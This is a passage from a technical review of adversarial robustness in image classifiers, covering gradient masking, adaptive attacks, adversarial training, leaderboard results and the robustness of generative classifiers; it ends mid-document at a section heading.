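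Defences that run a network many times in succession can make the gradient vanish or explode, because the chain rule multiplies one factor per pass. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 2 to about 10¹⁵. An attacker can bypass the whole chain with BPDA, or search over a different variable, such as the code z of a generator, so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

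These remedies are easy to misapply. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its developers tested it by applying BPDA to the whole process, even though the deletion step can be differentiated exactly. They also did not average over the randomness. An attack that combined BPDA with averaging reduced the defence's accuracy below that of the same network with adversarial training alone.

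### When a weaker attacker does better

A white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and use any black-box attack. If an attack without gradients fools the model on more images than one with them, the gradient must be misleading. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, calls this strong evidence of gradient masking.

For example, Square Attack alone reduced the accuracy of the model by Xiao and colleagues to 20.4%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 32.3%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. The estimate for the unchanged model had fallen from 52.4% to 18.5% and then to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers measured accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

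Transferred attacks provide a similar check, because they don't need the defended model's gradient. In its developers' own tests, the thermometer defence kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% against examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained network, a warning sign that the white-box attack was too weak.

A defence can pass one of these checks and still have its robustness overestimated. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) tested a network whose internal state starts at random. Its accuracy was 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for random models and 81.81% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They take this as the expected order when gradients are informative. But gradient-free attacks are known to struggle with random models, so this comparison is weak evidence here. Adversarial examples transferred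 from a plain network reduced accuracy to 70.59%, so the white-box AutoAttack had missed some. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the figure further.

Other warning signs can be checked without a second model. Accuracy should keep falling as the perturbation budget grows, and it should reach zero when there is no limit, since the attacker can then replace the image entirely. Random guessing within the budget should not find adversarial examples that PGD missed.

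### The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained models without adversarial training. They reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench scored 42.67%.

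The defence makes four copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and feeds all the copies to the network together. It then takes a prediction from many of the network's layers, not only the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack on the final layer mostly leaves the earlier layers' predictions intact. The defence adjusts the scores and takes, for each label, something like the third-highest score across the layers, so one badly fooled layer can't decide the result.

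Visual evidence also supported it. Changes that raised a label's score tended to look like that label to people, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan conjectured that a model with this property would also be robust.

But the design contains two of the obstacles described above. Its inputs are random, and the third-highest score comes from one layer at a time, so a small change to the image can abruptly switch which layer the gradient comes from. Its developers used the version of AutoAttack for random models but didn't adapt it to the defence. They tested only 128 images for the main CIFAR-10 result, so the 72% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. For CIFAR-100, their results also show that the attacks failed on only 37% of images. The 48% appears to be the accuracy after feeding the attacked images through the random network once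 more.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that the defence's loss changes in sharp spikes as the image changes, which makes its gradient a poor guide for attacks. When they adapted their attack to the defence step by step, robust accuracy in tests on 100 images fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

These figures are corrected. The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero because of a coding error, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. The code limited changes to 8/255 within each round, but each new round measured them from the already altered image instead of the original, so the total could grow to 160/255. One example reached 83/255, more than ten times the limit,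 and the changes were plainly visible. Zhang and Florian Tramèr, the re-evaluation's senior author, both acknowledged the mistake.

An attack can also make a defence look worse than it is if it changes images by more than the budget allows. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy only if every altered image stays within the budget. This is easy to check by comparing each altered image with its original, but no simple check can show that an attack has found every successful alteration within the budget.

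Even with a properly limited attack, Fort measured just over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defence, less than half the 48% originally claimed. He calls this result preliminary, and it too is an upper bound.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of labels, and most people chose the same labels as the model, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. Two selected images are weak evidence, but the standard budget is based on the assumption that no permitted change alters what a person would see.

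### Why generative defences are harder to test

Purifiers and diffusion classifiers usually combine all of these difficulties. They add random noise, run a large network many times, and need a lot of memory to differentiate through every run. Most therefore fall outside RobustBench's rules, and no standard test exists to catch a weak evaluation.

Attacking a purifier can take far more computation than attacking an ordinary classifier. Suppose a purifier runs its network 50 times per image, and the attacker takes 100 steps and averages 20 random draws at each step. The attack then needs 100,000 runs per image, compared with 100 for an ordinary classifier. At a hundredth of a second per run, testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 116 days instead of under three hours.

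Using fewer steps, fewer draws or an approximate gradient saves time but weakens the attack, which makes the defence look stronger. Talluri attributes inflated results for diffusion purification to incorrect gradients and too few draws. The problem is older than diffusion models. The PixelDefend paper, which introduced a purifier built on an earlier kind of generative model, reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and described an attack through the whole system as impractical. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 9% using BPDA, which avoids computing the difficult gradient.

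Testing fewer images makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. A robust accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point on 10,000 images and about 10 points on 100. A small sample can still expose a broken defence. Zimmermann and colleagues' generative classifier got none of 216 attacked images right, so its true robust accuracy was very unlikely to be above 1.4%. But a sample of that size can't show which of two defences is better when they differ by only a few points, as leading entries on a leaderboard often do.

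## How robust are convolutional classifiers, with and without adversarial training?

Convolutional classifiers are easier to test than generative defences. A standard one involves no randomness, runs once per image and has a usable gradient, so its measured robust accuracy is probably close to the truth. Without a defence, that accuracy is about 0%. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that an undefended WideResNet-28-10, a widely used convolutional network, correctly labels 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and none under attack with a budget of 8/255.

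On ImageNet, a benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, researchers usually halve the budget to 4/255, but undefended networks still fail. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran ten steps of PGD against an undefended ResNet-50, another convolutional network, on 500 images that it had classified correctly. The attack changed the network's answer on every image. When they chose a wrong label in advance, the attack made the network output that label 99.4% of the time.

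### Why tiny changes add up

One explanation, which Salvatore and colleagues credit to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, is that networks respond almost linearly to small changes. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights wᵢ, an attacker with a budget of ε can lower it by

ε · Σ|wᵢ|

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, here scaled from 0 to 1. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and an attacker can change each input by up to 8/255, the attack can lower the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. In a two-label classifier whose score is the log-odds of the correct label, that drop would cut the correct label's probability from 70% to 47%.

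Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If all the weights are equally large and each input value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by 0.017. The attack is stronger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. For a typical ImageNet input, with 150,528 values, the factor is about 388. A network can therefore tolerate considerable noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

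Real networks are only roughly linear. The linear account also doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit, though it does show that many small weights can add up to a large effect.

### Patterns too faint to see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial attack because they learn non-robust features, which are patterns in the training images that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so classifiers use these patterns along with the ones that people can see.

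Suppose, for example, that every brightness value in photographs of cats is on average 2 steps above some midpoint, and in photographs of dogs 2 steps below it. The values vary independently with a standard deviation of 50. A guess based on a single value would be right 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 3,072 values has a standard deviation of only 0.9, so a classifier that uses this average is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 steps can darken every value in a cat photograph by 8, which moves the expected average from +2 to −6, and the classifier then gets practically every such image wrong.

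Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly dependent on one another, and the patterns that networks use are more complicated than overall brightness. The example still shows why robustness might reduce accuracy. The faint pattern was real and useful, so a classifier that ignores it loses the accuracy it provided.

### A geometric explanation

Salvatore and colleagues propose a newer explanation. For each label, they consider the set of all possible images to which a network assigns that label with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary:

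d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. The value is 1 if the samples all lie on a line, and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction.

Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class have a value of about 10. The undefended WideResNet had a value of about 3,060, so the set fills nearly the whole space of possible images, and any image should be close to a member of every class's set. In a comparison of 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower values, though even the best had values of about 250. Samples from the undefended network look like noise to a person. Among the networks whose samples the paper shows, the most robust one produced a few that look like horses, dogs or deer.

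This correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems, because the search starts from random noise, which varies in every direction. If a tiny change is enough to reach 90% confidence, the resulting samples are still almost pure noise, so their measured dimension will be high. The measured dimension is therefore partly another measure of how easily small changes fool the network.

### How adversarial training works

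Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner part finds the permitted change δ that does the most damage to each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage on average. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, so PGD stands in for it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, follow a common recipe for CIFAR-10. Leaving out some refinements, one training step goes as follows:

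1. Draw a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images.
2. Add a random change to each image, within the budget of 8/255.
3. Hold the network's weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255. Ten steps are enough to cross the permitted range from one end to the other.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.

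The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. Many developers, including Bartoldson and colleagues, also replace the plain loss in the last step with TRADES, which is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the unaltered and attacked images. Giving the penalty more weight favours robustness over ordinary accuracy.

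In the cat and dog example, the attack reverses the faint brightness pattern so that it indicates the wrong label, and training reduces the weight on it. A difference of 60 brightness steps, such as that between a dark nose and pale fur, is still useful evidence after a change of 8 steps.

The ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Developers can avoid most of this extra computation by using a single attack step, but this sometimes causes catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly becomes good at resisting the one-step attack but loses its resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed this way in half of its runs, and adds a safeguard that prevented the failure in all four runs on CIFAR-10. The resulting ResNet-18, a small convolutional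 network, reached a robust accuracy of 50.45%. A method with several attack steps still did better, but used several times as much computation.

Longer training can also reduce robustness. In a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD, robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell significantly as training continued, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Developers therefore test robustness on held-out images during training and keep the most robust version of the network. They also add many more training images, now mostly generated by diffusion models.

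### Current leaderboard results

*VanillaBench*, which drew on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026, lists these leaders:

| Benchmark | Budget | Best model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average robust accuracy of all listed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (convolutional) | 93.6% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (convolutional) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% |
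| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L (transformer) | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

The ImageNet figure is higher than the CIFAR-100 figure even though ImageNet has ten times as many classes, but its attacker's budget is half as large and its images are far more detailed. All three leading models combine adversarial training with MeanSparse, a step added after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values.

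The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, and researchers have reported higher scores elsewhere. A survey, *Adversarial Training* (2024), lists a transformer with about a billion parameters at 71.0% on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4%. Wang attributes part of the vulnerability to the network's last layer, which multiplies its input features by a set of weights for each label. Wang replaced this layer in an existing robust model with one that measures how far the features lie from a typical point for each label. The change raised robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

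The new layer can hide gradients because it makes abrupt label choices and partly relies on the other images in the same batch. Wang recognised this problem and attacked substitute models instead, then added Square Attack. But under this protocol even the unmodified model scored 74.1%, slightly above the 73.71% its developers measured with AutoAttack. Until someone else attacks the new layer, 76.4% is best treated as a loose upper bound.

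### How far more data and computing power can go

The model that Wang modified came from Bartoldson and colleagues, who had asked whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved simply because nobody has trained a large enough network on enough data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted curves of the form

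L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters constants to be fitted. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with both unlimited. Their full version also lets the constants depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

The curves suggested that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which had 267 million parameters. A larger training run then produced the 73.71% model, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

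But the curves also level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. These figures are extrapolated so far that only their rough scale is meaningful. Still, with the methods of 2024, adding computing power was clearly not a practical way to close the gap.

To find out why the curves stop short of 100%, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, labelled the attacked images. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, far less often than on the unaltered versions. The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few of the four labellers recognised the original object. In 39% of these, the attack had made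 the object look to most people like one of another class, and the classifier had chosen that class too.

If people labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

This is better evidence than the two pictures that Fort showed to a lecture audience, but three colleagues are a very small panel. They also looked only at the model's mistakes, so removing images could only raise its score. The main point probably still holds. With a budget of 8/255, an attack on an undefended network looks harmless because the changes that fool the network mostly resemble noise. To fool a robust network, the attack has to alter features that people use too, and at 32 × 32 pixels that sometimes changes what the picture shows.

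### Does convolution itself matter?

An image transformer cuts a picture into patches and combines information between them, instead of sliding small filters across it as a convolutional network does. Both are usually discriminative, so comparing them tests the effect of architecture, not the difference between discriminative and generative models. The table pairs adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers of similar size. The largest pair comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), and the others from the survey *Adversarial Training*.

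| Parameters (millions) | Convolutional network | Robust accuracy | Transformer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | ResNet-50 | 35.5% | ViT-S | 36.6% |
| 26–29 | ConvNeXt-T | 44.4% | XCiT-S12 | 41.8% |
| 87–89 | ConvNeXt-B | 55.8% | ViT-B/16 | 53.5% |
| 197–198 | ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | Swin-L | 62.3% |

Each family scores higher in two of the pairs, by less than 3 percentage points. The two smallest convolutional networks differ by almost 9 points, although they are nearly the same size. ConvNeXt is a much newer design than ResNet, and its developers used a different training recipe. Size, design and training evidently matter more than whether the network uses convolution. The training recipes also differ within some pairs, so a gap of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence of a difference between the architectures.

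### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report accuracy on unaltered images, but seldom report what the same network would have achieved without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* provides this comparison for 186 models from the leaderboard, subtracting each of several reference accuracies from the robust model's own. The table shows the differences for two of these references, in percentage points.

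| Benchmark and budget | Robust models | Average gap to an ordinary network of the same architecture | Average gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

The gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, since the ordinary model may also have a better architecture or more training data. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but exact matches exist for only 90 of the 186 models, and for just 10 on CIFAR-100. The reference accuracies also come from other developers' training runs, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra training data. For the models with extra data, the accuracy lost to robustness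 may be larger than the gap.

The best robust models lose less accuracy on clean images than the average robust model does. The CIFAR-10 leader is only 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model, but it still misclassifies 6.4% of images, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary model. On ImageNet, the leader is 12.2 points behind. A hybrid that mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier has the smallest gap on CIFAR-10 at the per-pixel budget, 4.3 points.

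Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. An ordinary WideResNet gets about 96% of CIFAR-10 images right and none under attack, while the leader gets 93.6% and 75.28%. If a share a of all inputs is under attack, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when

0.936(1 − a) + 0.7528a > 0.96(1 − a)

which holds once a exceeds about 3%. This treats all errors as equally costly. A company that loses far more from a successful attack than from an ordinary mistake should accept the trade sooner.

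### Changes that the training did not cover

A network trained against one kind of change may have little protection against another. Most adversarial training limits the largest change to any single pixel value. An attack could instead limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, or the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A limit on the sum allows drastic changes to a few pixels if the rest stay the same, and training against small changes everywhere doesn't include such images.

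The survey *Adversarial Training* lists a ResNet-50 trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. It classified 67.4% of unaltered images correctly, and 35.5% under that kind of attack. Its accuracy was 18.2% when the attack instead limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and 3.9% when it limited the sum of the absolute pixel changes. A larger ConvNeXt scored 59.4%, 56.2% and 33.8% under the same three attacks. These limits have no common scale, so one network's results don't show which attack is inherently stronger, but the two networks can be compared under each attack.

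Outside a benchmark, an attacker can choose what kind of change to make. The printed glasses that fooled face recognition networks, for instance, change a small area of the image as much as the printer allows, which a per-pixel budget of 8/255 would rule out. Face recognition is a different task from ImageNet classification, so the figures here don't show how well adversarial training would protect those networks.

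### Attacks that carry over between defended models

Adversarial training pushes networks towards the same visible features, so they may also have similar remaining weaknesses. Wang and colleagues, who tested the undefended ResNet-50, examined this with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. They started with 500 images that all four classified correctly, attacked each classifier with a budget of 4/255, and then tested the altered images on the other three.

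On average, 5.8% of the images altered to fool one network also fooled another. Direct attacks succeeded on 14% to 42% of images across networks. Transferred attacks were between a tenth and a third as effective as direct ones. Architecture mattered less than training. Attacks made on an undefended ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that breaking one defended model can make the whole family vulnerable. That conclusion is too strong for these classifiers, because about 94% of the transferred attacks failed. The same simple attack transferred between undefended networks 2.8% of the time, only about 3 percentage points less often. Wang and colleagues expect the danger to grow as attacks on robust models improve, which is plausible but goes beyond their measurements.

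An attacker whose target has no defence may succeed more often by crafting images on a robust model than on an undefended one. With a larger budget of 16/255, images made to fool an adversarially trained Swin-B also fooled four undefended classifiers 78.5% of the time on average. Images made to fool the undefended ResNet-50 fooled three others only 6.2% of the time. Some of the difference probably arises because a change that can fool a robust network at this budget may hide or distort the object itself. The attacker doesn't have to train a robust network, because RobustBench offers more than 80 for download.

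## Why were generative classifiers expected to be more robust, and what did the tests show?

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kinds of change used in training. Researchers expected generative classifiers to offer broader protection, because a good model of what cats and dogs look like should assign a low density to any image that resembles neither, however the attacker produced it.

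The expected robustness of generative classifiers depended on the "off-manifold" conjecture, which holds that adversarial examples lie far from the real data. A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. A handwritten 7 scanned at 28 × 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. But sevens differ mostly in slant, thickness, proportions and a few other properties, so they should cluster around a surface with far fewer dimensions. Most small changes to the pixels move the image off that surface.

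In two dimensions it is easy to see why leaving the surface could fool one kind of classifier and not the other. Suppose members of class A lie near (−1, 0) and members of class B near (+1, 0), and that the second coordinate hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A discriminative classifier might use the score

x₁ + 20x₂

and output B when the score is positive. It labels practically every real input correctly, because 20x₂ is seldom larger than 0.6, so ordinary training has little reason to remove the weight of 20. But an attacker who lowers x₂ by 0.1 lowers the score by 2, which turns a B into an A.

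A generative classifier that fits a bell curve to each class resists this attack. Both curves are equally narrow in x₂, so the change lowers p(x|A) and p(x|B) by the same factor and the label stays B. The classifier could also reject the input, because the input's density has dropped by a factor of about e⁵⁰.

Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to photographs. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the classifier outputs "dog", then either the picture has become ambiguous or its density among pictures of dogs is unusually low. They add that this holds for a perfect model. A real model learns only from examples near the surface, and its training does little to constrain the densities it assigns elsewhere.

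### Ten models for ten digits

The idea's best early support came from Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. MNIST is a benchmark of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit, and classified an image by how well each decoder could reproduce it. The score for digit y is

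max over z of [ −|G_y(z) − x|² / 2σ² − penalty(z) ]

where G_y(z) is the image that the decoder for y draws from the code z, σ is a fixed noise level, and the penalty is larger for unusual codes. An attacker could fool the encoders, which are ordinary networks, so the classifier doesn't use them. It instead tries 8,000 random codes per digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

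This design comes with a guarantee. Let d be the distance from the image to its best reconstruction as the correct digit, and d′ the distance to its best reconstruction as any other digit. An attacker who moves the image by a Euclidean distance ε can raise d by at most ε and lower d′ by at most ε. Leaving the penalty aside, the label therefore can't change as long as

ε < (d′ − d) / 2

With the penalty included, the guaranteed distance averaged 0.69 on the test images, compared with 0.48 for an earlier discriminative method. The guarantee assumes that the search always finds the best reconstruction, which Schott and colleagues consider very nearly true but can't prove. It is also of little use for per-pixel budgets, because the usual budget on MNIST, 0.3 of the brightness range, allows a total Euclidean distance of up to 0.3 × √784, or 8.4.

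The table shows accuracy after the strongest of many attacks on each image. "Rounded" means the system first turns every pixel black or white.

| Classifier | No attack | Euclidean distance 1.5 | 0.3 per pixel | 12 pixels changed freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Convolutional network, rounded | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
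| Generative classifier | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Generative classifier, rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The adversarially trained network did best against the kind of change it was trained on and worst when the attacker could completely alter a few pixels. The generative classifiers weren't trained against any attack, but they kept about 80% of their accuracy when a few pixels were altered this way.

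Much of the robustness in the per-pixel column comes from rounding each pixel to black or white rather than from the generative model. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black (0) or white (1), so a change of 0.3 can't push them across the midpoint, and rounding erases it. Rounding alone raised the plain convolutional network's accuracy from 0% to 64%. Without rounding, the generative classifier's accuracy was only 8%.

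Successful attacks on the generative classifiers often produced images halfway between two digits, which people would also find hard to read. Schott and colleagues also tried to raise each model's confidence starting from random pixels. They could push the other networks above 90% on unrecognizable images, but not the generative classifier. This is partly because they add a constant to every label's score, which evens out the probabilities when all the densities are low. Without the constant, Bayes' rule can be as overconfident far from the data as logistic regression.

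Because the classifier runs a search for every image, it has no usable gradient, and it would not be eligible for RobustBench. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an unfair advantage. They tried to compensate by using estimated gradients, attacks that need no gradient, and an attack that moves the image towards its best reconstruction as another digit. Their results are still only upper bounds on the classifier's robustness. The method also worked poorly on photographs, at least at first, when a preliminary version labelled only 54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

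### Deep Bayes

Li and colleagues wanted a generative classifier that didn't need thousands of trial codes per label. Their deep Bayes classifiers are variational autoencoders that model the image x, the label y and the code z together. They tried several arrangements. In the one that usually resisted attack best, the code produces both the label and the image:

p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)

In other arrangements, the label comes first and influences the code, the image or both. To classify an image, the system draws K = 10 codes from the encoder for each label, computes

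log p(x, y) ≈ log [ (1/K) Σ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ|x, y) ]

and picks the label with the highest value. Dividing by q corrects for the encoder's preference for some codes over others. Li and colleagues also arranged the same parts into discriminative classifiers, where p(x) cancels out. That makes for an unusually clean comparison, because the networks differ little except in whether they model the image.

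One of their three detection tests rejects inputs with a low p(x). Another uses p(x, y) for the label the classifier has chosen, so if that label is "dog", it can reject an image that is plausible overall but implausible as a dog. The third compares the classifier's probabilities for all the labels with its average output for the chosen class, and rejects inputs for which its confidence is unusually high or low. Each test's threshold rejected 5% of unaltered training images.

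On 1,000 MNIST images, white-box PGD with a budget of 0.3 reduced the four generative versions to between 2.3% and 29.7% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network kept over 89% in their own tests. The claim that generative classifiers were more robust therefore applied only to comparisons with undefended networks.

Even that advantage depended on the attack. The best generative version had 32.5% accuracy on the full test set under PGD, but 5.6% under PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The table takes the lower of these two results for each classifier and shows the range within each group. The photographs show aeroplanes and frogs.

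| Images and budget per pixel | Four generative classifiers | Four discriminative classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 22.9–37.7% | 0.7–18.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.5–7.7% | 0.0–6.0% |
| Two-class photographs, 0.05 | 56.5–71.5% | 0.3–18.7% |
| Two-class photographs, 0.1 | 14.6–40.4% | 0.0–0.9% |

On MNIST, the two groups are almost equally robust at an attack budget of 0.3. The generative classifiers are clearly more robust at the smaller budget and on photographs. The photograph test used only two CIFAR-10 classes because the fully generative versions labelled fewer than half of the images correctly when tested on all ten. With two classes, they labelled 89% to 92% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95% to 97% for the discriminative networks. The attacks used only the 1,577 images that every classifier had labelled correctly.

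### Checks for masking, and attacks on the detector

Li and colleagues tested for gradient masking with attacks that did not use the classifiers' gradients. One attack estimated the gradient from the classifier's output scores. With a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST, the classifiers kept 55.9% to 79.0% accuracy under this attack, far more than under PGD, which uses the exact gradient. In another attack, they trained ordinary networks to imitate the classifiers and used adversarial examples made for those networks against the originals, which kept at least 40% accuracy. Because attacks with the exact gradient worked better than either alternative, they concluded that masking was unlikely to explain the robustness.

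These checks can show that a gradient is useful, but not that the attack made full use of it. The classifiers draw random codes for every image, and the main white-box attack did not account for this randomness. When Li and colleagues accounted for it, the best version's accuracy on MNIST fell from 57.4% to 35.5% at a budget of 0.2.

Li and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the detector together, using an adjustable weight to set how strongly the attack was optimized to avoid detection. With no weight on detection, the best version kept 35.5% accuracy, and the test based on p(x, y) detected 90.7% of the successful attacks. With a weight of 1, accuracy rose to 71.2%, but the test detected only 22.4% of the successful attacks. They concluded that the attacker couldn't break both parts at once.

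An attacker doesn't need to break both on every image, however. The share of images that were misclassified and also escaped detection was

(1 − 0.712) × (1 − 0.224) = 22%

compared with 6% when the attack ignored the detector. (The paper prints identical figures for two different classifiers at this setting, so one pair may be a copying error. At a weight of 0.1, the share was 16% to 17% for both.) So rejection helped considerably on MNIST, but an adaptive attack still got through about a fifth of the time.

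The detector did much worse on photographs. At a budget of 0.05, the test based on p(x, y) caught only 6% to 17% of successful PGD attacks, with its threshold set to reject 5% of normal images. When the attack targeted both the classifier and the detector at a budget of 0.1, the two versions tested kept about 60% and 30% accuracy, and the detector caught about 6% and 1% of the successful attacks. By the same calculation, roughly 38% and 69% of the attacks succeeded unnoticed. Li and colleagues suspect that the attack exploited a "hole" in the model, a region near the data where the density is wrongly high. They blame the decoder's pixel-by-pixel measure of error, which works poorly for natural images.

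One workaround is to model the internal features of a discriminative network instead of raw pixels. Li and colleagues did so on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and found better robustness and detection than with the discriminative network alone. *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (Wang, 2020) fitted a similar model to a network's final scores and kept about 95% accuracy. Both classifiers, however, depend on a discriminative network that an attacker can manipulate.

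### House numbers in place of animals

The detectors' trouble with photographs fits a broader finding about densities. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, and then computed the density it assigned to photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They reported density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of brightness values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

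CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per value and house-number images 2.389. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical house-number image a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image, the kind it had trained on. Variational autoencoders and a model that predicts one pixel at a time did the same. A flow trained on celebrity faces also assigned higher density to house numbers than to faces. Averaging five separately trained flows made no difference.

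An unfamiliar image can have a high density, as a simple distribution shows. A point made of 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, nearly always lies about √3,072, or 55, from the centre. The density is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that draws practically never land there.

Images of house numbers have similar average colours to CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie closer to the centre. For a restricted kind of flow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation in which a dataset with the same mean and a smaller variance always gets a higher density, whatever the flow's weights. Consistent with this, moving all the pixels towards mid-grey raised the density in their experiments, and images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

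A rule that rejects images with a low density p(x) would therefore accept the house numbers. Li and colleagues suggested also rejecting images whose density is suspiciously high, but left that for later work.

These results leave open whether generative classifiers resist adversarial examples. Unlike a model of images in general, a classifier needs densities that differ between classes so that it can choose between them. One could still hope that an image moving from one class to another passes through a region where both densities are low.

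### A nearly perfect model that fails

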